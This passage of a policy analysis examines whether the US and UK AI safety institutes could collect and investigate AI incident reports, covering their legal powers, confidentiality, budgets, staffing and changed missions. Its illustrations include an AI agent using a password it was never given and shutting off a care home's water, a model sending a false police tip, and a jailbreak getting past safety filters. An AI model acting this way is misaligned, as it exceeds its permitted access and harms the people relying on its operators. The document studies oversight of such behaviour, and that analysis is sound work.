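- **Individual reporters.** A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline. A report from an AI developer would normally pass through its lawyers. The nearest equivalent would be to let engineers report on their own, but the employee protections in California and Illinois cover certain serious concerns, and a password that had already expired probably isn't one of them.
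- **Specific rules on secrecy.** The three state laws exempt incident reports from public records laws. A report to CAISI would fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Whether a near miss counts as either could be a matter for argument, and the 2024 researchers wanted the government to settle such questions in advance.

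Congress could provide some of these by statute. But there are so few frontier developers that a report could be traced to its source even with the names removed. Confidentiality would therefore require keeping the whole report secret, and fewer people would learn from it.

Kolt and colleagues suggested an incentive that does not require immunity. Under their principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from others, and commercially sensitive details would go only to government. A developer that reported the law firm's near miss would then get early information about failures in competing models. An institute could try this now, but it would have to offer more than the Frontier Model Forum, whose members already share some of this information without government involvement. The institute's own test results, including whether a reported failure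 also occurs in other models, might be enough.

### Would an institute press the companies it depends on?

An institute's relationships with developers help it hear about incidents, but they could also make it reluctant to challenge those developers. Suppose the CAISI analyst suspects that the developer left the bakery out of its report. She can press the developer about it, but the developer also decides whether CAISI gets its next model before release, and everyone in the office knows this. An institute in this position might come to accept the answers it is given, even if it never suppresses a finding.

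For CAISI, political pressure may add to this dependence. The Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, two former officials say CAISI staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics of that arrangement fear someone might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

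Outsiders have little way of telling whether the risk the critics describe has come true. CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. If it published them, readers could at least compare its findings with those of independent testers. For now, it is hard to credit CAISI with the impartiality that the 2024 researchers asked for, even if its staff are acting properly.

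One answer to the objection is that developers also depend on the institutes, which give them feedback on their models and tests that draw on classified knowledge they can't obtain elsewhere. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that it values the relationship. But a company might make the same request for an overseer that it found undemanding.

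A recipient of reports doesn't always need to press for answers. NASA doesn't chase pilots who fail to report, and it doesn't need to, because the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board investigate accidents and have the legal powers to do so. A similar arrangement could work for AI. Pressing would achieve little in the law firm's case, because an institute can't ask about an event it has never heard of. Someone does need to press the care home, but it doesn't have to be the institute. An institute's reluctance to press is therefore tolerable if another body has the power to demand answers and learns of the incident without relying on the institute. For frontier models in the United States, the closest thing to such a body is the attorney general of California, whose counterparts in New York and Illinois will take on a similar role in January.

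## What can a receiver without legal powers not do?

CAISI and AISI can ask a developer for an incident report, the logs behind it or a fix, but the developer can refuse all three. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says companies currently decide how, when and what to report. The White House tried to change this in October 2026, when its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, called incident reporting mandatory for all AI companies. But the task force's statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

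### The institutes' legal footing

No statute establishes either institute. CAISI works under the general authority of NIST, which Congress created and, in a 2020 act, directed to develop voluntary AI standards. Only Congress could abolish NIST, but the commerce secretary can rename, redirect or close CAISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June that would establish the centre in statute. The centre's leadership is also unsettled. ABC News reports that a new director lost the job within days in April 2026 and that the replacement resigned after a few months. NIST's head has also been the centre's acting director since then.

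AISI is part of a government department and has no separate legal existence. Ministers moved it to the Cabinet Office without an act of Parliament and could close it the same way. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make the institute more independent and to make developers' voluntary commitments binding, but Parliament has passed no such law.

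If an official at either institute promises to keep a report confidential or not to forward it, that promise depends on ministers or a commerce secretary, who may have left office or changed their minds a year later.

### Powers over developers

An institute without legal powers cannot require a report. It can invite reports, and the federal guidance of October 2026 recommends notifying the government. Voluntary reporting works for incidents that a developer is willing to discuss or expects to become public anyway, but it works badly for cases like the law firm's near miss.

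American cybersecurity policy relied on voluntary reports for years before Congress moved to a mandatory system for critical infrastructure in 2022, after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). CISA missed the statutory deadline for the detailed rule, which was still waiting for White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). So passing a statute doesn't guarantee reports either, at least in the first four years.

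A receiver without legal powers can't demand records. The CAISI analyst from the previous section can rerun the water company's repair job on her own copy of the model, but she can't make anyone give her the logs of the real event. Even if CAISI's agreements with developers included a duty to share logs, its obvious remedy for a breach would be to end the agreement, which would cut off its own access to the developer's models.

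**Entering and inspecting.** Much of the evidence about an AI incident is in internal messages, training records and engineers' memories. Institute staff can visit a developer's office only if invited, and the developer chooses whom they meet. Inspectors from the US programme for dangerous biological agents, by contrast, can enter a registered laboratory without warning and read its records. Lacking this power matters most for models that a company uses only internally, because no customers can notice a problem.

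A receiver without legal powers cannot make a developer preserve evidence. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the October guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agent did. The guidance is voluntary, and a developer may have deleted the data before anyone asks for it. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Some incidents take longer than that to surface. Hoefer describes a model under test that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic did not detect it until late September. If a similar event on a customer's account took as long to notice, the data could be gone.

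American companies must preserve evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a near miss rarely gives them reason to expect one. When a developer supplies the model and a customer runs it, it is also unclear what evidence each should keep. NIST lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

**A receiver without legal powers can't order a fix or a withdrawal.** Suppose the developer blames the water company's exposed password and leaves the agent running for its other customers. CAISI can show the developer its test results and urge it to pause. It could also warn the other water companies directly, but it would need to know who they are, and the customer list is another record it can't demand. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work, but a developer that disagrees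 can let it resume at once.

Neither institute can fine a company for failing to report. They could criticise it publicly or stop testing its models, but stopping the tests would hurt the institute as much as the company. Reporting can also expose a company to criticism. The Philadelphia police criticised the delay after Anthropic told them about the false tip. A company that never mentioned such a tip would have avoided that criticism unless someone else traced the tip.

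A penalty alone would do little to get near misses reported, because an enforcer has to discover that one went unreported before it can punish the failure to report. Inspections, protected whistleblowers and reports from customers make discovery more likely.

### Protecting what a developer submits

A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that such a report would be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Developers therefore worry both that the public will obtain the report and that someone will use it against them in court.

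American law protects companies fairly well against public disclosure of their reports, through the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information. The leading case on voluntary submissions concerns safety reports. An association of nuclear plant operators gave the nuclear regulator reports on events at its members' plants, on condition that they stayed private. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for them. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the regulator could withhold information a company had volunteered if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The judges reasoned that disclosure would discourage companies from volunteering more. In 2019 the Supreme Court adopted a broader reading of "confidential" for the whole exemption, which also favours companies.

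A developer that reported the law firm's near miss to CAISI could rely on these rulings, but the information would still have to count as commercial, and a 2016 amendment lets agencies withhold a document only if they can foresee harm from releasing it. The Freedom of Information Act also has an exemption for classified material, which might cover incidents that CAISI investigates in classified facilities.

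British law leaves more to judgement. AISI belongs to a department that must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Three exemptions could cover a voluntary report:

- Section 41 protects information that someone supplied in confidence, if releasing it would give them grounds to sue. A court deciding whether they had such grounds would consider the public interest.
- Section 43 protects trade secrets and commercial interests, unless the public interest in disclosure outweighs them.
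- Section 24 protects national security, subject to the same balancing test.

If a model had cut off water to a care home, the residents' families would have a serious public interest argument for releasing the incident report under the Freedom of Information Act. Parliament could remove the uncertainty about whether AISI can withhold such reports by exempting it from the act. It did this in 2022 for ARIA, a new research funding agency, but has done nothing similar for AISI.

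The second worry is harder to answer. Even if an agency is exempt from releasing a document under freedom of information law, a court can still order a company to produce its own copy. The care home's lawyers could request the developer's report to CAISI and the emails its engineers wrote while preparing it.

Congress has solved this problem for other recipients. Under a 2002 statute, companies can voluntarily give information about critical infrastructure to a protected programme, now at CISA, and nobody may use the submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. The 2022 cyber reporting statute keeps incident reports out of evidence. Another law bars plaintiffs in damages suits from using the accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes. These protections cover the reports but not the underlying facts, so the care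 home could still obtain the agent's logs. The water company might therefore have more protection when it reports the night's events to CISA than the developer would when it reports them to CAISI.

Existing law doesn't obviously fill this gap. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical details of cyber threats. Those details might include how an agent got past a control, but probably not a full account of why it tried. The act is close to expiring, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). In November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit for 12 months the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, as Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes. That advice could reassure a developer worried about a federal regulator, but it doesn't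 bind courts or state attorneys general, and the task force can withdraw it.

### The federal reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly required frontier developers to report to a federal agency with legal powers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, covered companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold the states later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report their training plans, their protections for model weights and their safety test results. These were capability reports, and the order didn't require developers to report incidents after release.

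The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that helps presidents secure industrial production for national defence. Companies were to begin reporting in January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The recipient was BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, which also surveys defence industries. The Act supplied two of the powers that the institutes lack. It lets the government demand information, with fines or imprisonment for wilful refusal, and it restricts disclosure of what companies submit in confidence.

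In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring developers to notify it every quarter of relevant training and then answer its questions within 30 days. Critics doubted that the statute authorised this. The statute lets the government collect information for purposes connected with defence production, a description that fits indefinite quarterly reporting on the safety of commercial software less easily than it fits a survey of what the defence industry can supply. Supporters answered that the armed forces would depend on these models and that the government needed to know whether they were reliable and secure.

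No court settled the argument. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never finalised the rule. The duty lasted less than 15 months. It rested on much stronger legal powers than any CAISI has, but a president had imposed it by executive order, so the next president could remove it without asking Congress.

### What would a recipient need beyond notice?

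Two months later, in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research proposed a duty that Congress would write into law. The proposal borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and it has three stages.

Before releasing a frontier system, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable risk of, for example, a major cyberattack or a loss of human control. An incident is any event, including a near miss, that weakens a claim in that document. If the developer of the water company's agent had claimed that its models don't use credentials they weren't given, the events at the bakery and the law firm would both count as incidents.

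The developer must notify a government agency immediately after discovering an incident, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency coordinates the emergency response if one is needed.

Once the danger has passed, the agency can use two legal powers. It can obtain documents, logs and access to the model to find the cause, and it can require all relevant developers, including those that had no incident, to improve their security.

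Ortega uses an invented attack to show why an agency would need these powers. A developer discovers that someone has used its model to prepare deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid, and tells the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid. Twenty days after the report, it obtains the full record of the attacker's exchanges with the model and finds a new jailbreak that defeated the model's safety filter. It then orders developers to test their systems against that jailbreak before release.

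Notice alone would have protected the grid from that attack. But a developer writing within 24 hours usually knows more about what happened than about why, and the agency could not have found the jailbreak without the records. Notice alone also would not have let it require other developers to test for a weakness that had so far caused trouble only for their competitor. Ortega's precedents also involved more than notice. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, for instance, the nuclear regulator began a research programme on fire safety, and it issued new rules in 1980.

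Under the proposal, a developer could reduce its duty to report by making fewer claims, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case to make sure it contains the important claims. Ortega leaves open whether the agency would have the technical capacity for these investigations. The scheme also covers only publicly released systems, so it would have missed the model that submitted incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website during testing in 2026. Ortega notes that the scheme could extend to systems that developers use internally.

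### Can a partner agency supply the powers?

Defenders can reply that the institutes don't need these powers if another agency has them. Ortega's own aviation example supports this. The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot make rules, so the FAA writes the ones that result. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in 2009, for example, the FAA raised the minimum flight time for co-pilots to 1,500 hours.

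The NTSB can't regulate, but its own statute lets it demand records, enter crash sites and question witnesses. Its example shows that an investigator can work without the power to order a fix, but not whether one can work without the power to see the evidence. An institute that relied on a partner for evidence would have to persuade the partner to act before the logs were lost, possibly based only on a two-page summary from the developer.

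No American partner is ready to supply all the missing legal powers. CISA's statute allows it to subpoena companies that fail to report, but the mandatory reporting rule isn't in force and applies to critical infrastructure operators, so it might cover the water company but not the developer. State attorneys general can seek penalties under the three state laws, but those laws' definitions leave out most near misses. BIS, the recipient under the 2023 order, still has its export control powers, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them against a developer that was also working with CAISI. In the European Union, the AI Office both receives reports and has enforcement powers.

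### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. The US government and AISI had both helped test those safeguards. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. The licence requirement applied to access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

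Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic said less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The department let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

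The letter's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that treating a model itself as controlled technology is novel, and notes that BIS had said in three published opinions that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) observes that, without broader safety rules, the department may have no option but to issue private, one-off directives.

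Such a directive is a poor substitute for the missing powers because it can restrict who uses a model but doesn't entitle an investigator to logs or specify what a developer should repair. In the water company's case, it might have led the developer to switch off the agent everywhere without anyone learning why it took the password.

The letter also bears on the promise that CAISI is not a regulator. S&P Global (2026) reported that at a House hearing in July, a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether his bureau had done its own analysis. Kessler replied that another part of the department handled assessments, and cited CAISI. He didn't establish that CAISI had assessed the Amazon finding before Lutnick sent the letter. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Still, any developer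 following the hearing would have learned that CAISI's assessments can inform a decision to restrict its product. Kessler added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't use the voluntary process for sharing models before release.

CAISI still makes no rules, so the promise remains literally true. But it is worth less to developers, who care about the consequences a report might have for them, not which office in the department imposes them. The damage is limited. The finding came from Amazon, so silence would not have protected Anthropic. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It had strong reasons to promise this after having its main product switched off, so the promise is weak evidence that it is willing to be open. Its decision in October to report the visa applications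 to the government is better evidence, although the State Department already had the applications in its own system.

The department could adopt a rule that keeps incident reports to CAISI away from BIS, much as the FAA bars itself from using most of the reports that pilots send to NASA. Developers could then confide in CAISI more safely, but CAISI could not call on BIS when a developer refused to act, and the same secretary would supervise both offices. The NTSB, which investigates air crashes, posed a similar problem because it began inside the Department of Transportation alongside the FAA. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975.

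## Do the institutes have the staff and money for the work?

Neither CAISI nor AISI has a budget line for incidents. On its current budget of about $10 million a year, CAISI couldn't run a full intake office for incident reports without giving up most of its testing. AISI has roughly eight times as much and could afford one if it did a little less research.

### Current budgets and staff

AISI had a budget of £66 million in the 2025–26 financial year. In its research spending plans, DSIT, AISI's department at the time, allocated it £60 million a year after that until 2029–30, a cut of about 9% before inflation. In its annual report of July 2026, DSIT (2026) said AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models. Computer Weekly reports that when the government broke up DSIT that month, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, asked for reassurance that AISI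 would keep up its momentum. He expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, which he compared to three generations of frontier models.

ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts it at $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The loan covered only two years, so it should have run out in September 2026. For 2027, NIST requested $27 million for CAISI, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase (*Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*). White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). But Congress had not agreed to the increase by June, and a House draft gave NIST's laboratories slightly less than NIST had requested (Gates and Szakal, *NIST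 Budget Update*, 2026).

NIST's budget request doesn't give a separate staff count for CAISI. NIST's AI programme has 93 posts in the 2026 fiscal year, and CAISI gets less than a fifth of the programme's money. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 29 people and leave nothing for computing.

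NIST would spend the whole increase on testing and research. It plans 34 new posts, including five for AI evaluations scientists and two for specialists in cyber offence, but none has incidents in its title. Some of the new staff could presumably help with incidents, but NIST's target for the extra money is for CAISI to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 instead of four. The NIST cybersecurity programme that published the workshop report on incident management would lose $4.5 million.

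The European Commission has said that the EU AI Office employs more than 125 people. That figure includes lawyers, economists and policy staff as well as the safety unit, so it is a poor guide to how many people could investigate an incident. In 2025 the Commission also offered contractors about €9 million to help it assess serious risks from general-purpose models, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

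### What would an intake office cost?

The researchers who proposed a federal reporting office in 2024 estimated that it would need 15 full-time staff and about $8 million a year. Staff would cost $6 million, at $400,000 each. Another $1.5 million would pay for reporting systems, and the remaining $500,000 for outreach and training. The researchers based these figures on the budget of the CISA team that handles software vulnerabilities, and expected the office to receive between 100 and 1,000 reports a year.

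If each of the 15 employees works 1,800 hours a year, the office has 27,000 hours of staff time. With 100 reports a year, it would have 270 hours and $80,000 for each. With 1,000, it would have 27 hours and $8,000. In 270 hours, or about seven weeks, an analyst could investigate an incident in some depth. In 27 hours, she could read the report, question the developer and find the right agency to deal with it, but she probably couldn't reproduce the failure. Both estimates of hours are too high, because some employees would manage the office or maintain its computers.

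The cost estimate is for an office that sorts capability reports and leaves other agencies to confirm them. Most of these reports would come from a few companies that test their models about once a quarter. An incident office would receive more varied reports. The table applies the same budget to a rising number of reports. The last two rows are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Assumption | Reports a year | Staff time per report | Cost per report |
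|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate from 2024 | 100 | 270 hours | $80,000 |
| High estimate from 2024 | 1,000 | 27 hours | $8,000 |
| High estimate, plus nine near misses for each report | 10,000 | 2.7 hours | $800 |
| As many reports as NASA receives from aviation | 100,000 | 16 minutes | $80 |

Near misses might take less work to handle than the third row suggests. If the developer of the water company's agent searched its logs, it might find 400 occasions on which the agent tried a password it hadn't been given. The developer could send them all in one spreadsheet every quarter, with the law firm's case on a single line, and an analyst could look for the few that differ from the rest without opening 400 files.

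Reports from the public are harder to batch because many people describe different things in different ways. The 2024 researchers suggested giving known reporters, such as developers and professional testers, an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue. AI models could now do much of the first reading, which would cut staff time considerably. The office would need to run them on its own protected computers, and it might not want a developer's model to decide how urgent a complaint about that developer is.

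Incidents involving agents would probably be fewer but take much longer to investigate. Suppose three people need two weeks to reproduce the water company's failure and read the results. At 40 hours a week each, that is 240 hours. Fifty such investigations a year would take 12,000 hours, or 44% of the office's time. If the office received 1,000 reports in total, it would have less than 16 hours for each of the other 950.

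An $8 million office would take up four-fifths of CAISI's current $10 million budget but only about a tenth of AISI's. CAISI might be able to run one for less. Pay and benefits for the new posts in NIST's request come to about $203,000 per full-time employee, half of what the 2024 researchers allowed, although their figure may include overheads. If NIST can hire suitable people at that rate, fifteen of them would cost about $3 million, excluding office space and computing.

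IFP's analysis suggests that even the $27 million request would leave CAISI short of money. IFP estimates that a "limited" CAISI would need $26 million a year and couldn't work AI incident response into industry standards. A CAISI able to do everything the administration has assigned to it would need $84 million. IFP may be too pessimistic about the limited version, since CAISI helped write the NIST, NSA and CISA guidance on incidents in October 2026 with much less money. But writing the ten voluntary practices in that guidance takes far less work than answering incident reports all year.

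### Nights, clearances and computers

Keeping one person at a desk around the clock to take incident reports means covering 8,760 hours a year, which takes about five employees, a third of the proposed office. An on-call rota would be cheaper. CISA's existing 24-hour operations centre could do it for even less by answering the phone and waking a specialist in an emergency, such as an AI agent closing valves on a Sunday night. This would work if the person answering knows which calls are urgent.

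**Security clearances.** Some incidents will involve foreign intelligence services or weapons, and an analyst without a clearance can't read the classified information the government already has about them. A top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, so the office would have to hire well before it needed people. It would also normally have to hire US citizens, which rules out many researchers at American AI companies. Agencies also have to be able to share what they know with cleared staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on a proposal by OpenAI, argues that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use classified knowledge in testing models don't yet exist in usable form. CAISI may be further ahead than most agencies, because its agreements with developers allow classified testing.

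The office would need secure storage for the agent's logs and isolated machines on which to run the model. The logs may contain the water company's passwords and customer records, and a model with its safeguards removed would be valuable to a thief. The 2024 researchers wanted to keep the most valuable commercial secrets, such as training methods and model architecture, out of the reports, but that is harder with incidents. The $1.5 million in the 2024 estimate was for systems that receive and share reports, so running models would cost extra. IFP allows for computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, but that figure is for evaluations in general.

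Reproducing an agent's failure is close to what evaluators already do. IFP notes that evaluators try many setups to find out what a model can do, then go through hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to check how it reached its answers. Someone who has only handled paperwork for a regulator couldn't take on this work in an emergency.

### Pay and conflicts of interest

NIST's request includes about $144,000 to $169,000 in salary for each new technical post. Leading AI companies commonly offer experienced researchers more than $500,000 a year, including shares. IFP recommends using special hiring authorities to pay senior researchers and team leaders above the normal federal ceiling, which was about $195,000 in Washington in 2025, but the government still couldn't match industry pay. AISI can't match it either. Its job advertisements have offered most technical staff between £65,000 and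 £145,000, yet it has recruited more than 100 technical staff. Some good researchers will evidently accept lower pay for interesting work and access to unreleased models.

CAISI may find it harder to make that offer. It has lost staff since its mission changed in 2025 and has had no permanent director since July 2026. The planned move of three senior officials to the White House would be a further loss to such a small office. According to Reuters, the commerce secretary had already invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. A researcher thinking of leaving a well-paid job might reasonably wait to see who will be in charge.

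The people best qualified to investigate a developer's incident often used to work for that developer. Suppose CAISI hires an engineer who helped build the water company's agent. She knows what its logs record and where the gaps are. But US criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, so she can't take the case while she holds shares in her old company. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and even if she sold them, ethics rules would normally keep her off the case for a year after she left the company.

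These rules cause more problems in a small office. If four of 15 staff came from the same developer, an incident there could leave 11 people to do the work, possibly without anyone who understands the system. The rules also miss some conflicts of interest. They apply once an employee starts negotiating for a job with a company, but not to someone who hopes to work there in two years and might well hesitate to write a harsh report.

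More money from industry would make this worse. IFP supports creating a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for fellowships and other work at NIST. That may be a sensible way to hire people who develop tests for chemical weapons risks, but a company that reports incidents shouldn't pay the people who investigate them. An incident team could instead recruit from cybersecurity firms, universities and accident investigation agencies, and ask former employees of AI developers for technical advice on cases that don't involve their old employers.

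Hiring independent people doesn't fully solve the problem if they use the developers' methods. Khan warns that an institution that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology. Khan also points out that the government could acquire the missing talent and methods itself. Government testing might be faster than building an industry of private assessors, Khan adds, because there are only about five frontier developers.

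### Competing with pre-release testing

Incident work and pre-release testing need the same people. A developer can tell CAISI weeks in advance that a new model is coming, but incidents happen without warning. If an incident happens in the week a new model arrives, the manager has to choose between finding out why a model already in use shut off someone's water and checking whether the new one might help to make a weapon.

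If testing a new model takes six people four weeks, or 960 hours, the 50 agent investigations described above would take as much time as testing 12 models. That is more than the eight evaluations NIST hopes to publish in 2027 with the extra money. AISI has over 100 technical staff, who work at least 180,000 hours a year in total, so the investigations would take less than 7% of their time. AISI could probably handle them without cancelling tests, although its agent specialists would be much busier than everyone else.

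Delays to testing would matter more if testing became compulsory. Under the OpenAI proposal that Khan examined, CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If a serious incident kept the evaluators busy past that deadline, an untested model could reach the public.

Some of the work on incidents would also help with testing. Once CAISI has built a simulated water network to study one agent, it can run every later model through the same network. IFP expects a set of tests to last for years before it needs a major update, and the staff who built it to move on to other work. Incidents would also give evaluators a better idea of what to test for. Before the water company's incident, they might not have thought to leave a password in a shared folder in a test.

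## How did the 2025 change of mission narrow what the institutes collect?

The 2025 changes narrowed the range of harms that the institutes study, and so probably the range of events that their staff would consider relevant. They did not cut off an existing flow of incident reports, because neither institute seems ever to have run a formal intake for them. Both governments dropped discrimination from the institutes' work and played down wider social harm, and weapons and cyberattacks became the core of the work. The American centre's scope began to widen again within two months, and by October 2026 it included AI agents that act outside their instructions.

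No law names either institute as a recipient of incident reports, and neither has published a list of the events it wants reported. Anyone deciding whether to send one of them a report has little guidance beyond its mission statement.

### What the founding documents covered

In its 2023 plan, DSIT gave the British institute the broad aim to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. It listed four priorities for early testing:

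- help that a model could give to people who want to do harm, for example with cybercrime, biology, chemistry or disinformation
- effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination
- weaknesses in safeguards and in the security of model weights
- loss of control, for example over a model that deceives its operators or copies itself to other computers

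Of the four, DSIT mentioned incident reports only for effects on society. It expected to study these effects partly after release, "drawing from usage data and incident reporting". Testers can ask a model for weapons instructions in a laboratory, but they can't easily find out there whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, because that depends on who uses it and for how long. When the government narrowed the mission in 2025, it removed effects on society, the part for which the institute most needed outside reports.

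DSIT also suggested that the institute could support a process for companies to disclose information to public safety bodies, where regulators didn't already provide one. It presented both this and the process for public reports of harm as possibilities, with no date or budget.

The US Department of Commerce described the American institute in much less detail. The institute would set standards and provide places to evaluate emerging risks and "address known impacts", a phrase broad enough to cover most incidents. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, adds the tasks of reducing algorithmic discrimination and supporting AI that protects privacy.

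### The British change of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the new name reflects the institute's focus on risks to national security and on crime. The institute and the Home Office would set up a criminal misuse team, which would begin with subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The release states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

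Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which put biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the institute's first subjects for testing. The institute may never have done much of that work, in which case the government mostly dropped a plan rather than existing work. But a member of the public would have thought a report of discrimination was welcome after reading the 2023 plan, and would not have thought so after reading the 2025 release.

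Kyle (2025) also wrote to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, to explain what would happen to the dropped subjects. The department would deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce bias and discrimination. The letter does not describe either as a place to send complaints, so it moved responsibility for bias to other programmes without naming a new recipient for reports of it.

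The letter widened the institute's scope in one respect, with an instruction to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". It also still covered loss of control, since Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

On 29 May 2025, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that an early draft of the announcement left the American institute's responsibilities largely the same. Five days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a name that dropped the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed "under the guise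 of national security".

Under the statement, CAISI must concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also assess rival countries' models, including any backdoors in them, and track international competition in AI. Abroad, it must resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help secure American dominance of AI standards. The statement does not mention discrimination, privacy or the authentication of AI-generated content, which were all part of the institute's work in 2023.

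The statement doesn't mention incidents, and its three examples are all things that testers can measure before anyone is hurt. The word "demonstrable" could still favour incident reports, because the best demonstration of a risk is an event in which it caused harm. The duties on competition create a different difficulty, because a report that an American model had failed badly would be useful for security but awkward for an office that also promotes American technology.

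CAISI's published work has mostly followed this list. FedScoop reports that the government chose chemistry when Scale AI asked which area of national security its partnership with the centre should start with. NIST's pages include recent assessments of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The centre no longer publishes its model assessments, according to ABC News, but it still publishes guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft about measuring uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know.

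The centre's second change of name had less effect. At the end of September 2026, President Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). The centre was using its current name by mid-October. Terrill reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. Taken literally, the term would exclude the fairly simple software that many employers use to rank job applicants, but the government uses it for all AI. The mission on NIST's page is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

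### Eight incidents under the old and new missions

The table shows how the documents above treat eight kinds of incident. "Named" means a document mentions the harm or the risk behind it. The other entries, apart from the one stated exclusion, are judgements, and someone else could reasonably fill in several of them differently.

| Incident | UK, 2023 | UK, from February 2025 | US, 2023 | US, from June 2025 |
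|---|---|---|---|---|
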